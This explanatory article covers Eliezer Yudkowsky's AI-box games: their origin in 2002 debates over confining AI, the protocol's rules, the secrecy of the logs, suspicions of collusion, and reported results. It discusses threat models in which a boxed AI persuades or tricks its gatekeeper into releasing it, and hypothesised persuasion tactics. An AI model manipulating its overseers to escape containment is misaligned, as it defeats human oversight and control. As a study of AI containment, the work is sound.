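# Yudkowsky's AI-box games: their rules, stakes and reported results

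## What disagreement was the game meant to settle?

The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing the AI-box experiment in 2002 because of an argument about whether confinement could make a very capable AI safe. It is a two-player game played over text chat. One player, the AI party, plays an AI confined to a computer, and the other, the Gatekeeper, plays the only person who can release it. They talk for about two hours, and the AI party wins only if the Gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI out. Yudkowsky played the AI in all five of his games on record.

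Yudkowsky was 22 and signed his messages as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute was new. In a note he later added to *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky dated its creation to July 2000. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he had described what he thought was needed to design a benevolent AI, which he called "Friendly". He is much better known now, and The Spectator called him "the leading prophet of AI doom" in *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (2025).

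A participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that reports of the first games went to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had started for discussing the most shocking kinds of future technology (the name stands for "Shock Level 4"). SL4 had split off from the Extropians list, which the Extropy Institute launched in the 1990s for people with high hopes for technology. Members of the Extropians list included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*.

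### The box and its one opening

Yudkowsky kept encountering the proposal that an AI should be confined to a "box" until its programmers are satisfied that it is safe. The box would be sealed hardware with no network connection, no machinery for the AI to control, and only one text link to the programmers.

Without the line of text, the box would work perfectly, but nobody would get anything out of the AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that developers could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete, but the AI would then be "safe, but useless". The programmers also need the channel to find out what they have built. In the version that Yudkowsky quoted in July 2002, people would keep the AI in "until it convinces us that it's Friendly". An AI that is merely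 very good at convincing people might meet that condition as easily as a Friendly one.

Doubts about confinement were older than the game. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which the mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium, argued that confinement was impractical in principle. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked at home with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, so that one of your years lasts about half a minute for them. Over some years of your time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. The masters would act on the advice without seeing where it led, so you wouldn't have to persuade them to release you.

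Yudkowsky thought the weak point of an AI box was the person guarding it. He had held this view for some time before the first game. In *Re: purpose of AIs*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he could do "basically nothing" to keep down even a mild transhuman, which he pictured as having sixteen times a human's processing power and being four times as smart as he was. In the same discussion, he said that "the AI-in-a-box faction" was in real trouble partly because letting the AI out was the correct thing to do, and that anyone in a mood to reason would probably come to agree. By July 2002, his posts instead described the AI's release as an attack, in which it would "hack into the surrounding humans mentally".

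### From the proposal to a bet

Yudkowsky (2002) condensed the argument into a short dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments*. He posted it to the Extropians list on 6 July under the question "Does this conversation sound familiar?", and it also appears on his web page about the game. The dialogue is a composite of conversations he said he kept having, so it gives his opponents' case in his own wording. He calls the speakers Person1 and Person2, and Person2 is plainly Yudkowsky.

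Person1 proposes keeping the AI in a box, meaning sealed hardware with one communications channel to the original programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. Person2 grants that this might work for an AI that is dumber than a human, but says that a transhuman AI would just convince the programmers to let it out. Yudkowsky used "transhuman" in 2002 for an AI that thinks both faster and better than any human. Person2's reason is that "Humans are not secure," not that the AI will find a flaw in the hardware.

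Person1 doesn't see how an AI could get out just by talking "if I didn't want to" release it. This assumes that the AI can't change what the Gatekeeper wants. Person2 replies that the AI would make Person1 want to release it, and that a mind both faster and better than a human one can "probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

Person1 then holds firm, making three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that Person1 can always just say no. Anyone can, and Person2 doesn't need to deny it, because the AI is trying to get a willing yes. The second is that Person1 can't imagine anything that even a transhuman could say to change that. This is presumably true, but it only describes what Person1 has thought of so far. Person1's position depends on the third claim, that there is "no chance" of persuasion. That claim covers every message that any mind could compose, and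 Person1 supports it only with the ability to refuse and the failure to think of a message that would work.

Neither speaker has a transhuman AI to consult, so more talk will do little to settle their disagreement. Person2 offers a game in a private chat channel, with Person2 as the AI and Person1 as the Gatekeeper. Person1 may resolve to believe anything, as strongly and as far in advance as Person1 likes. They will talk for at least two hours, and if the AI is still in the box at the end, Person2 will pay Person1 $10.

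In the dialogue, Yudkowsky claims that a transhuman AI could take over a human mind through a text terminal (the takeover claim). His opponents claim that a person who has firmly resolved to keep the AI in cannot even imagine being persuaded, and so will not be (the refusal claim). Yudkowsky acknowledges on his page that both claims are very strong.

Both claims could be false. The refusal claim would be false as a general rule if one message would work on one resolved person. The takeover claim requires more, because the AI has to find such a message for whoever is on duty. Some resolved people might give way to a transhuman AI while others hold out indefinitely. That would still count against the box as a safety measure, which works only if every Gatekeeper holds out in every conversation, but it would fall short of what Yudkowsky was asserting.

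### What a win by a human could show

Michael Wiik, on the Extropians list, called the idea of settling this with two people and a chat window "ridiculous" and asked what such experiments would prove. He pointed out that the person simulating the AI might lie, and that the first lie could be the agreement to follow the rules. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, replied on 7 July that lying would not help, because the AI wins only when the Gatekeeper personally sends an email saying "I let the AI out". He added that the AI party could not cheat on the rules without the Gatekeeper's consent, and that getting this consent "shows something in itself".

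People repeatedly propose keeping an AI in a box. Yudkowsky asserts that the AI could manipulate the humans around it despite any digital or physical precautions. They reply that they can't imagine anything a transhuman AI could say that would convince them against their will. He says, "The point of the AI-Box experiment is to show that they are wrong."

A person played the AI partly because nobody in 2002 could hold a real conversation with a machine, as The Spectator noted in its retelling. But a win is also more convincing because the player is only human. Let h be the chance that a human AI party talks a given Gatekeeper into releasing the AI, and t the chance that a transhuman AI would do so. A transhuman AI can type anything a human can, and it should be better at choosing what to type, so t ought to be at least as large as h. If the human wins, h is clearly above zero for that Gatekeeper,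 so t must be too, and the claim that the AI has "no chance" is false. If the human loses one game, h is probably low, but t could still be anywhere from h to 1.

So a win for the AI player counts against the refusal claim, but the game can do little to settle the takeover claim. A loss barely weakens that claim, and a win doesn't establish it, because persuading one person in two hours falls far short of being able to take over any mind at a terminal.

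A Gatekeeper's loss is also relevant to readers who are sure they would do better. Their evidence that they would refuse is that they feel certain and can't imagine the winning message. If the Gatekeeper felt equally certain beforehand, couldn't imagine the message either, and then released the AI, that evidence is not worth much as a guarantee. Yudkowsky seems to have had these readers in mind when he wrote on 9 July about the "AI-boxers", his name for people who rely on the box. He said one reason for keeping the conversations secret was that he did not want AI-boxers "logicking themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them".

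Yudkowsky was not entirely consistent about whether the game was a demonstration or an open test. On 8 July Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, suggested running it as a role-playing scenario with his gaming group. Yudkowsky was interested, but asked him to label any results as role-play, because role-players want both sides to have a fair chance. The experiment didn't require that, and he wrote that a hopeless position for the AI party "would have been a fair answer to the question". On his page he also says that the aim is to resolve a disputed question and that nobody should expect a fair game. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of showing that people are wrong. A string of losses would have been a fair answer to whether a human can win as the AI, but that question is narrower than the one the two sides were arguing about. All these statements also date from July 2002, after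 he had played twice and won both times, so they explain the test as he saw it once he knew the results.

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer on the list, accepted the inference from the weaker mind to the stronger one. Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, wrote that he would never have believed that two hours of conversation could change the minds of people with "seemingly a firm commitment", and that a superintelligence should be "far more able to convince people". But he asked how firm the commitment had been, what the Gatekeepers imagined would happen if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box. He suggested that third parties question the Gatekeeper in public before the game, and offer reasons for holding out, so that outsiders could judge the Gatekeeper's resolve. His questions bear on the comparison between h and t, which is sound only if people guard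 a pretend AI about as hard as they would guard a real one.

Colin Hales had a different objection. He thought an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box to begin with. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to retreat to a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or to propose training the AI in the open and boxing it afterwards. He wrote that all of this is moot "if one can clearly demonstrate that the humans cannot keep the AI in ...". In *RE: AI-Box Experiments*, Hales (2002) replied that the scenario was "nice as a game but flawed as a potential real situation", and that developing a mind in isolation was "a recipe to construct an AI worth fearing". He wanted the AI out of the box from its first day, so a Gatekeeper's defeat would not have counted against his view.

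Yudkowsky's case against boxing was broader than the part he could test in a chat room. In their 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people often mistake it for a claim about manipulating paranoid gatekeepers, though they do think a sufficiently smart AI could probably do that. Their general point, which is close to Vinge's, is that an AI can act through anyone who follows its instructions. In their example, the AI may talk only to a trusted woman called Alice. To build new technology on its instructions, she must carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand, so she becomes the AI's arms and legs without anyone persuading her to release anything. They also call the old debate "rather quaint", now that AI companies routinely connect their systems to the internet. The games couldn't settle whether Alice would be a problem, even if a Gatekeeper gave in or refused for two hours.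 They bear on the narrower question of whether a determined person can be sure of saying no. By his own account, Yudkowsky won the first three games and lost the last two.

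## What did the written rules require of each player?

Before the two games in 2002, Yudkowsky explains on his page about the experiment, the players had agreed only to keep the conversation secret and to talk for at least two hours. After playing both games, he used his experience to write a longer set of rules, the protocol. On 6 July, within days of the second game, he suggested it to the Extropians list for future tests.

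Yudkowsky says he kept to the AI party's half of the protocol in the first two games anyway, and that he wished he had set the Gatekeeper's half earlier. So the first two Gatekeepers had not agreed in advance to most of the duties the protocol gives a Gatekeeper. If this affected the results, it probably helped the Gatekeepers, because they could have used moves that Yudkowsky later ruled out. Perhaps one of them tried to, which would explain his wish, but the secrecy keeps outsiders from checking. They also have to rely largely on his word that he observed the AI party's limits. He described the last three games only briefly and did not mention which rules the players used.

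### What the AI party may use

The AI party has to win by talking. Yudkowsky forbids the AI party to offer "any real-world considerations", and his first example is a promise to pay the Gatekeeper. He also rules out real threats. These limits don't apply inside the story, where the AI can promise the Gatekeeper immortality or a trillion dollars. The only money the protocol allows is the handicap, which the AI party pays if the AI is still in the box at the end.

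The ban is harder to apply to arguments than to money. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, by a later player, Tuxedage, reports a win as the AI, and one reader responded with a guess about how such wins happen. The reader assumed that threatening to kidnap the Gatekeeper's children would break the rules, but suggested that the AI party might instead argue that superintelligent AI is coming soon, and that those children will suffer for it unless the Gatekeeper commits now to releasing any AI that asks, including the pretend one. The reader had no transcript, so I would not put much weight on the guess as an account of any actual game, but it does show an ambiguity in the rule. An AI party who argued this way would offer nothing and make no threat that he or she could carry out. The words "any real-world considerations" seem broad enough to cover this, but the example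 of a payment suggests a narrower ban.

To win, the AI party also needs the Gatekeeper to make a real decision to let the AI out. Tricking someone into typing "You are out" in answer to another question doesn't count. Getting the Gatekeeper to accept something that a real AI could obviously use to escape doesn't count either. Yudkowsky's two examples are a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, which builds things molecule by molecule, and "input-only access" to the internet over a connection that can send arbitrary HTTP GET commands. A GET command is the ordinary request a browser makes to fetch a page. The address it requests can contain any text the sender likes, so an AI with this access could send messages out.

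Requiring the Gatekeeper to decide to free the AI makes the game harder for the AI party than escape would be for a real AI, which would have no reason to care whether anyone had decided to free it. A Gatekeeper could build everything the AI designs, as Alice does in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, and still collect the handicap afterwards. Yudkowsky justifies the restriction by arguing that someone who says an AI could take over a human mind through a text terminal ought to be able to win without a bribe or a verbal trap.

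### How long the Gatekeeper has to listen

The Gatekeeper's main duty is to keep talking to the AI for a minimum time, which the players fix beforehand. The game can run longer if the AI persuades the Gatekeeper to stay. When Finney marvelled that people had changed their minds in just two hours, Yudkowsky corrected him the same day. Two hours is how long the Gatekeeper "*has to* listen", and Yudkowsky's game with David McFadzean, the second Gatekeeper, had lasted around four hours.

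Suppose a game with a two-hour minimum starts at eight in the evening. If the Gatekeeper announces at half past eight that nothing will ever change their mind, they must still stay and talk until ten. From then on they can leave at any time, and they win if they haven't released the AI. The AI party can concede whenever it likes, but before ten that is the only way it can lose.

For about two hours, McFadzean could have won by leaving. Nobody outside the game knows why he stayed. He may have felt close to giving in, or he may simply have been enjoying himself. Either way, the rules didn't force him to keep talking until he gave in, and persuading him to release the AI took more than "two hours of conversation".

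The requirement to talk is also easy to meet. Tuxedage complained that it lets a Gatekeeper type "k" after every message without considering it, or chat with other people during the game, and banned both in revised rules. A Gatekeeper who played that way under Yudkowsky's protocol would be hard to beat, but the result would be weak evidence of whether a person can consider the AI's case and still refuse.

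### Ways of avoiding the argument

Several of the protocol's rules stop the Gatekeeper from ending the argument without answering it. For example, Yudkowsky doesn't allow the Gatekeeper to announce, during the minimum time, that any plea for freedom will lead to the destruction of the AI's hardware. A real laboratory could adopt that policy, and it might be sensible, but we can't learn how well it would work from an AI party's win. It would be an odd policy for the people Yudkowsky was arguing with, because they wanted to keep the AI in the box until it convinced them that it was Friendly, and it could only do that if they let it argue.

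A Gatekeeper might also ask for something that no human player could produce. Yudkowsky's example is "Unless you give me a cure for cancer, I won't let you out." If the AI party had to supply a real cure, the Gatekeeper could repeat the demand for two hours and never face a harder question. So the AI party may say that it has provided the cure, and both players then treat the cure as real within the story. Similarly, if the Gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI party can say that the week has passed, and the conversation continues.

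The Gatekeeper also cannot pass the decision to a committee or a superior, because the protocol gives the Gatekeeper's character sole power to release the AI and the right to do so. This is one of the less realistic parts of the set-up, since an organisation that took the danger seriously would presumably not leave the decision to one person. But the rule suits the dispute, because Person1 had said "I can always just say no", and a Gatekeeper who answers that the board would never approve hasn't tested that claim.

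### Who decides what is true, and who decides what happens

The AI party supplies most of the facts in the story. If the Gatekeeper runs a test on the AI, the AI party reports the result. The AI party also provides the backstory, such as who built the AI and what has been going on outside. This is some of the work of a gamemaster, who describes the world to the other players in a tabletop role-playing game, but the AI party also wants the story to end with the AI's release.

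That mixture can confuse players, because the AI in the story may lie while the person playing it also has to state facts that both players will accept. A reader of the forum post *ai box experiment are people still interested* raised this problem with Tuxedage's revised rules and wanted some way to tell the player's statements about the setting from the AI's own claims. Yudkowsky's protocol could cause the same confusion, since the Gatekeeper has to accept the AI party's statement that the week has passed but may doubt the AI's claim that it loves humanity.

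In return, the Gatekeeper has two powers, including the final say in disputes about the rules. This is why Yudkowsky could tell Wiik that the AI party had no way to cheat without the Gatekeeper's consent.

The Gatekeeper's other power is to refuse. Yudkowsky allows the Gatekeeper to resist by any means, including "logic, illogic, simple refusal to be convinced, even dropping out of character". A Gatekeeper who can't answer an argument may say so and still keep the AI in the box. They may also point out that they are in a chat window with no real AI, and ask for their ten dollars.

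No rule requires the Gatekeeper to do in the game what they would do in real life. Almost anyone who wants AI built at all can describe some evidence that would persuade them to release an AI. If the Gatekeeper had to act on that evidence, the AI party could stipulate in their first message that it had arrived, and every game would end almost immediately.

### The rules in one short game

In a hypothetical game, the Gatekeeper opens by promising to release the AI in exchange for a cure for cancer. The AI party replies that the cure is attached and that hospitals have confirmed it works. The Gatekeeper can't object that the attachment is empty, because the rules forbid demands that nobody can simulate. The Gatekeeper also can't announce that the patients died, because the AI party reports the results of tests.

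However, the Gatekeeper does not have to keep the promise. The reader who suspected blackmail in Tuxedage's games also pointed out that a Gatekeeper can ask for the cure, receive it, and then say it was all a joke. The rule establishes that the AI has cured cancer, but not that it is safe to release. One might reasonably find an AI that can cure cancer more alarming than before.

Next the Gatekeeper asks for a week to think, and the AI party replies that a week has passed. Perhaps ten seconds have passed in real time, so the Gatekeeper has used up an excuse for delay but little of the minimum time. The Gatekeeper needn't have reached any conclusion, though, because the AI party controls how much time passes in the game but not what the Gatekeeper thought during it.

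Finally, the Gatekeeper might say that engineers will inspect the AI's source code for hostile intentions, and the AI party might report that they found none. The Gatekeeper may not claim that the engineers found some, since that would be making up a test result. They can still refuse to release the AI on the grounds that a mind much cleverer than the engineers could have written code that would pass their inspection. Even if the AI party has a good reply, the Gatekeeper can say "no" without giving a reason.

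By this point the Gatekeeper has received everything they asked for and has still refused. The rules never forced a release, but the Gatekeeper's original reasons for refusing are gone. They began with "not until you've cured cancer" and "not until I've had time to think". Once the AI party has met those conditions, the only answer that will hold is "no, whatever you show me". Some people will find that easy to type, but it may be uncomfortable for those who came in believing that they were keeping the AI locked up only until they had good evidence, because they now have to explain why no evidence would do.

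Under Yudkowsky's protocol, the AI party can skip ahead five billion years, but the Gatekeeper can still refuse to let it out, even if they accept that their character has become an expert on minds by then. Another reader of the same forum post thought the rules were stricter than this. That reader concluded from the cancer-cure rule that the AI party could declare that five billion years had passed and that the Gatekeeper now understood how minds work, and the Gatekeeper "would just have to let it go", perhaps twenty seconds into the game.

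### Why the rules don't aim at fairness

It is hard to say which side these rules favour. The AI party controls most of the facts and has an opponent who can't leave, but the Gatekeeper can ignore those facts and judges any dispute about the rules. Yudkowsky wanted to answer a disputed question and had no interest in balancing the two sides.

Yudkowsky drew the contrast most clearly in his exchange with Sandberg about role-playing. Sandberg thought a well-made scenario would give people a stronger motive to keep the AI in. He suggested that the Gatekeeper could be a committee or could answer to a public, and imagined one player at a computer as the AI, with everyone else together in a room. He worried that his own gaming group would make it too easy, since they had just accepted an offer from a posthuman character with a bad reputation. Yudkowsky replied that a role-playing version should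 probably let the AI escape through a Trojan horse, a gift that does something its recipient hasn't noticed.

Sandberg agreed, but thought the AI should only be able to exchange information. It could give someone code and suggest running it, but it couldn't run the code itself or stop people from spending years checking it for a back door. He considered it handwaving for an AI player to claim that the vibrations of its voice were firing the right neurons in the listener's brain. He also disputed Yudkowsky's idea of role-playing. He wrote that experienced players don't need a winner, and that the interesting thing is what happens when players' aims conflict.

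Sandberg hoped to learn how a containment effort might go wrong, so he needed an AI with believable powers and people who could take precautions against it. Yudkowsky wanted a yes-or-no answer about one kind of failure, so he could let the AI party skip the years of checking and announce that the code had passed, since bad code can't win the game in his version anyway. Sandberg's design seems the better guide to how a real box might fail, but a committed believer in boxes could have disputed its results indefinitely, because every escape would have depended on what the players had assumed about the code.

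### Whom he would play

On his page, Yudkowsky limits the game to people who advocate boxing as a way to contain a transhuman AI and who say they can't imagine how even a transhuman AI could persuade them to release it. Someone who only doubts that Yudkowsky could persuade them would not qualify.

Yudkowsky required opponents who doubted that a superintelligence could talk its way out, because beating someone who already thought it could would not have refuted anything that person believed. His opponents were therefore not a representative sample of the public, or of the people who might one day guard a real AI. They were more confident than most, which could have made them harder to persuade, or could have meant that they had thought less about what they might hear. He relaxed this requirement for the three later games, whose Gatekeepers were offering thousands of dollars and seemed to him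 more curious than convinced that an AI could not persuade them.

The policy also relies on what people say about themselves, and anyone can claim that they can't imagine being persuaded. The public interview that Finney had proposed would have helped with this. Yudkowsky called the proposal "a very interesting point" and promised to suggest it the next time he set up a game. He later added it to the variants on his page. It is not known whether any of his last three Gatekeepers gave such an interview.

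### Variants he proposed

The rules on Yudkowsky's page end with ideas for other people to try, including having several Gatekeepers. The AI party's chances would then depend heavily on how many of them it had to persuade. Suppose it has an independent 30 per cent chance of persuading each of three Gatekeepers. If any one of them can release the AI, the chance of release is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If all three must agree, it falls to 0.3³, or just under 3 per cent.

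Those figures probably wouldn't hold in a real conversation. Gatekeepers who can talk to each other may strengthen each other's resolve, or the first to weaken may help the AI persuade the rest. Still, the calculation suggests why the standard rule against committees matters so much. A win against a lone Gatekeeper gives no direct evidence about a box that three Gatekeepers must all agree to open.

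Another variant lets the AI win by tricking the Gatekeepers into accepting a Trojan horse. Yudkowsky adds a third-party judge to this version, who follows the chat and decides whether the trick has worked. The Gatekeepers can't report the loss as usual, because they don't know they have been fooled. Judging would be difficult, because the AI party only states that it is supplying a blueprint, and the judge must decide what the imaginary machine would have done. The judge would also learn what the players said, so they would have to trust one more person to keep it secret.

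Yudkowsky recommends setting aside much more time for variants this complicated. He says he doesn't have that much time himself, so people who want to try them will have to do so without him. None of the five games on record is known to have used them.

Years after his last recorded game, Yudkowsky suggested, in a comment on a web forum, a version harder for the AI party. It removes the protection the protocol gives the AI party during the minimum time. The Gatekeeper can win at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told friends that they will do so as soon as the game starts. The AI party gets to send one sentence first.

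## Why were the conversations secret, and how were results reported?

Yudkowsky's protocol kept the secrecy rule from the first two games. Whatever the result, neither player may ever reveal anything about the conversation except the outcome, unless both consent.

One of Yudkowsky's two reasons for secrecy is that the players shouldn't have to worry about embarrassment, since the AI party may have used trickery and the Gatekeeper may have been obstinate. Trickery is likely because he frees the AI party from "all ethical constraints that usually govern persuasive argument". If the AI party telephones to swear that the AI is being honest, the Gatekeeper should assume the call may be another tactic. Few people would argue like that, or admit to being moved by it, if strangers were going to read the conversation.

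The same protection makes the game less like guarding a real AI. A laboratory would presumably record everything its AI typed, and a guard who let it out would have to explain the decision to colleagues. Yudkowsky's Gatekeepers had to admit releasing the AI but never had to say why, which may have made it easier to give in.

His other reason is that, without the log, AI-boxers can't pick out the decisive argument and declare that it wouldn't have worked on them. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls setting this condition when he first offered the bet, because he didn't want future opponents to tell him that they "would have done it differently". If he remembers correctly, he didn't invent the reason afterwards to hide how he had won.

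On 9 July 2002, Zero Powers, a member of the Extropians list, asked to see the two conversations. Yudkowsky refused for the same reason and added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives complete control of a computer, so taken literally, he was claiming to have a method that works on anybody. He was almost certainly joking, and someone with such a method would not have lost two later games.

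A commenter on the 2008 essay raised a serious objection to the secrecy, arguing that if Yudkowsky had found a weakness that a real AI could exploit, he ought to publish it so that people could guard against it. Another commenter worried that people who had learned to resist one argument would overestimate their protection against others. It is hard to say whether secrecy or publication is more dangerous without knowing what Yudkowsky typed.

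Secrecy kept readers from saying "I would have resisted that," but it also let doubters say that the reported result had never happened. Yudkowsky quotes a member of the Something Awful web forums who concluded that either "the tests are faked" or Yudkowsky was an evil genius. A published log would have helped only a little, since two players willing to lie about a result could also fake a log.

The rule does little to explain the continued silence, either. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game between other people. The Gatekeeper promised readers that the result was honest but would not discuss the conversation. One reader replied that the two players could change the rule, so citing it was like saying that they had decided not to talk. The same is true of Yudkowsky's games, except that either player can keep the other silent by refusing consent.

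### How outsiders learn the result

Yudkowsky suggests that the players announce the game and the handicap on a public forum before they start, because otherwise an AI party could hide his failures. If an AI party had a one-in-five chance of winning each game and played ten in private, he would have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of winning at least once, and he could report a win without mentioning the other games.

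If Yudkowsky announces a game, people will expect to hear how it ended, but they can't tell from the announcement whether he played others. He never got around to adding his last three games to his page, but he disclosed in 2008 that he had lost two of them, which one would not expect from a player who was hiding his failures.

After the game, the loser reports the result. The Gatekeeper sends a message admitting it if they let the AI out, and the AI party sends the message if the AI is still in the box. The loser reports because a winner might be tempted to make a false claim, while a loser normally has no reason to unless the two players have privately arranged it.

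Yudkowsky also asks a Gatekeeper who has a digital signature to sign the admission, though a Gatekeeper without one can send an unsigned message. The sender produces the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A signature stops the AI party from forging the admission, but it doesn't show that the admission is true.

Only the players see the game, so only they know whether they kept to the rules. Yudkowsky instructs the Gatekeeper to create a secret, invitation-only channel on IRC, an older text chat system. If the players follow all his suggestions, the public learns that they agreed to play, how much the AI party stood to pay, and what the loser says happened.

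The public interview that Finney proposed would have provided evidence of how determined the Gatekeeper was, which neither an announcement nor a signature can provide. The game could have stayed secret, because Finney asked only for a transcript of the interview.

An interview might have changed the result, since people who have just explained in public why they will never give in have an extra reason not to. It also would not have exposed a dishonest Gatekeeper, because an accomplice could give a convincing interview, which would make his surrender look even more impressive.

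### Did the players collude?

Ron Garret, a commenter on the 2008 essay, thought the AI party had probably paid the Gatekeeper to report a loss. He imagined the AI party saying that they both knew the game was fake, that he had just sent $500, and that he would send another $500 if the Gatekeeper claimed to have let him out. Garret called this by far the more probable explanation "from a strictly Bayesian point of view".

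Bayes' rule does not really support Garret. To compare two explanations, one multiplies the odds between them before seeing the evidence by how much better one of them predicts that evidence. An honest win and a bought win would both lead the Gatekeeper to send a message admitting defeat, so the message barely changes the odds. Garret must already have thought that a dishonest pair of players was much more likely than a determined person changing his mind in a chat. Someone who finds changes of mind less surprising could reasonably believe the same message.

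Yudkowsky denies in the essay that he bribed the other player. He would probably deny it even if he had, so other evidence matters more. One commenter pointed out that bribery would have been a serious risk for Yudkowsky, because the Gatekeeper could copy the offer, publish it and end his career. The secrecy rule would not stop a Gatekeeper who took a bribe and later decided to reveal it.

Another commenter considered whether Yudkowsky might have invented the first two Gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. He would have had to create two convincing identities and maintain them long enough that they didn't seem made for the purpose. The commenter thought it would be easier to falsify the mailing list's records, but a five-minute search turned up evidence of Russell from other sources.

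The later losses are better evidence that Yudkowsky did not arrange his wins. A commenter who said he had let the AI out asked why Yudkowsky would have played two later games for large sums, and lost them, if he had arranged the earlier wins. If Yudkowsky had bought those wins, he would have had little reason to expect that he could talk a stranger out of thousands of dollars.

This reply is good, though Yudkowsky may not have lost much. In the offer he quotes, the Gatekeeper would pay him $5,000 if he got out, so losing may mainly have meant missing the prize and ending his winning record. Large stakes also don't prevent collusion, because he could have promised to return a willing Gatekeeper's money. The losses matter because he evidently had no arrangement with those Gatekeepers. He must have thought by then that he had a real chance of winning, and the simplest explanation is that he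 had won honestly before. He may have faked the early games and only later played honestly, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

### Did he argue that a win would be good publicity?

Other readers suspected that Yudkowsky had won with an argument about the game itself. A commenter called Silas suggested that Yudkowsky only had to convince the Gatekeeper that people should hear that the AI had got out, because this would interest them in making AI Friendly.

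Robert Miles, another commenter, gave a more detailed version. In it, the AI party first persuades the Gatekeeper that someone will probably build a dangerous AI sooner or later, and that it will always be able to talk its way out of a box. The AI party then argues that if a well-known test seems to show that boxes work, more people will rely on them, which could destroy humanity. Preventing that matters far more than $10, so the Gatekeeper should pretend that Yudkowsky persuaded him and never tell anyone how. This would explain the silence afterwards, because a Gatekeeper who accepted the argument would also have a reason to keep it secret.

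Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented that he had assumed this as soon as someone described the game to him. He found it less likely after learning more about the set-up, but more likely after learning that Yudkowsky had sometimes failed. He suspected the technique would work some of the time.

Whether the protocol allows the publicity argument depends on how one reads the ban on "any real-world considerations". If the ban covers every reason drawn from the real world, the argument clearly breaks the rules. But Yudkowsky writes of considerations that the AI party may not "offer", which suggests something of value offered in a bargain, and he ends by forbidding "real-world material stakes" other than the handicap. If the ban covers only such offers and stakes, the AI party may point out consequences that he has not arranged and does not control.

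The narrower reading fits the wording better. Miles defended it too, although he doubted that Yudkowsky had used the argument, because he didn't think Yudkowsky would break the spirit of his own rule. The AI party may also try to influence how the Gatekeeper uses his final say over the rules, so a Gatekeeper convinced by the publicity argument could have ruled it legal.

The requirement that the Gatekeeper "really, voluntarily" let the AI out is a bigger problem for Miles's version. If the Gatekeeper only pretends that Yudkowsky persuaded him, his report is false, and the two players have colluded for a cause instead of for money. But if he releases the AI because he sincerely wants the public to hear of a release, his decision is voluntary and his report is true.

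Even the sincere version would show little about a real box. The Gatekeeper would give up ten dollars to warn the world about AI, whereas a real guard who opened the box would cause the disaster. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky would still have convinced his opponent that gatekeepers are fallible, which was the point of the experiment. Another compared this to faking the cloning of Sasquatch to prove that it could be cloned. That comparison seems fair if the Gatekeeper was pretending.

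There is some evidence that at least one Gatekeeper didn't lose this way. The commenter who defended Yudkowsky against the charge of collusion wrote that he had let the AI out and still favoured boxing where it makes sense. Someone who had given in to warn the world against boxes would probably think worse of them, though he might have thought both the warning and the boxes useful.

### "The hard way"

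Yudkowsky has given one hint about his method. He felt obliged to answer after readers of Hacker News, a technology forum, voted a topic called "Ask Eliezer Yudkowsky" onto its front page. He wrote that there was no "super-clever special trick" and that he "just did it the hard way". He repeated this in the 2008 essay and added that he had not violated the spirit of the experiment.

Readers have used the hint to dismiss other people's theories. In the discussion of *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a commenter called JGWeissman answered one theory by quoting the hint and the ban on real-world considerations. If Yudkowsky was telling the truth, he didn't pay a bribe or win with a single clever line. But convincing a sceptic that a false sense of security could doom humanity might take hours of hard work, and an AI party who read the ban narrowly could do it without feeling he had broken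 the spirit of the game.

Russell Wallace, the Gatekeeper in one of the later games, joined the discussion of the 2008 essay and told Silas that there had been "no cheap tricks". He wrote that he and Yudkowsky had followed the spirit and the letter of the protocol. Silas objected that this depended on what Wallace counted as a cheap trick. Garret thought the publicity argument was within both too, so Wallace's answer didn't rule it out.

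Garret also asked how anyone could know that Wallace wasn't a character Yudkowsky had invented. Wallace replied that he hadn't let the AI out. This is a fair answer, since an invented witness would have been more useful to Yudkowsky by confirming a win. But Wallace was therefore vouching for a game that Yudkowsky lost, and he had no first-hand knowledge of how Yudkowsky won the others.

Garret then signed up to play the AI himself, against a different opponent. He prepared by assuming that secrecy was necessary for success, which led him to an approach he thought had a good chance. He said he couldn't reveal it even if it worked, because anyone he told could correctly reply that it would never work. He later reported that he had lost.

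## Who played in 2002, for how much, and with what result?

Yudkowsky played two games in 2002, one in March against Nathan Russell and one in July against David McFadzean. Both Gatekeepers released the AI. His page about the experiment gives the names, months and sums of money. Only his 2008 essay describes how each game came about, and it leaves out the names, so matching its two stories to Russell and McFadzean depends on the order in which he tells them.

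### Nathan Russell, March 2002

The first game began when someone asked Yudkowsky why people couldn't build an AI and keep it isolated in the computer, where it could do no harm. Yudkowsky replied, as he usually did, that a superintelligence would persuade them to let it out. The other person found it "hard to imagine ANY possible combination of words" that would make him go against something he had strongly resolved to believe. Yudkowsky offered to pretend to be the AI, and to pay him $10 if he kept it in the box for the whole experiment.

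These may not be Russell's exact words, since Yudkowsky was writing six years later and introduces the remark as one people usually make. But *AI in a box* (Arepo, 2011), a forum post about the first two games, similarly reports that the first Gatekeeper believed he was unlikely to release the AI.

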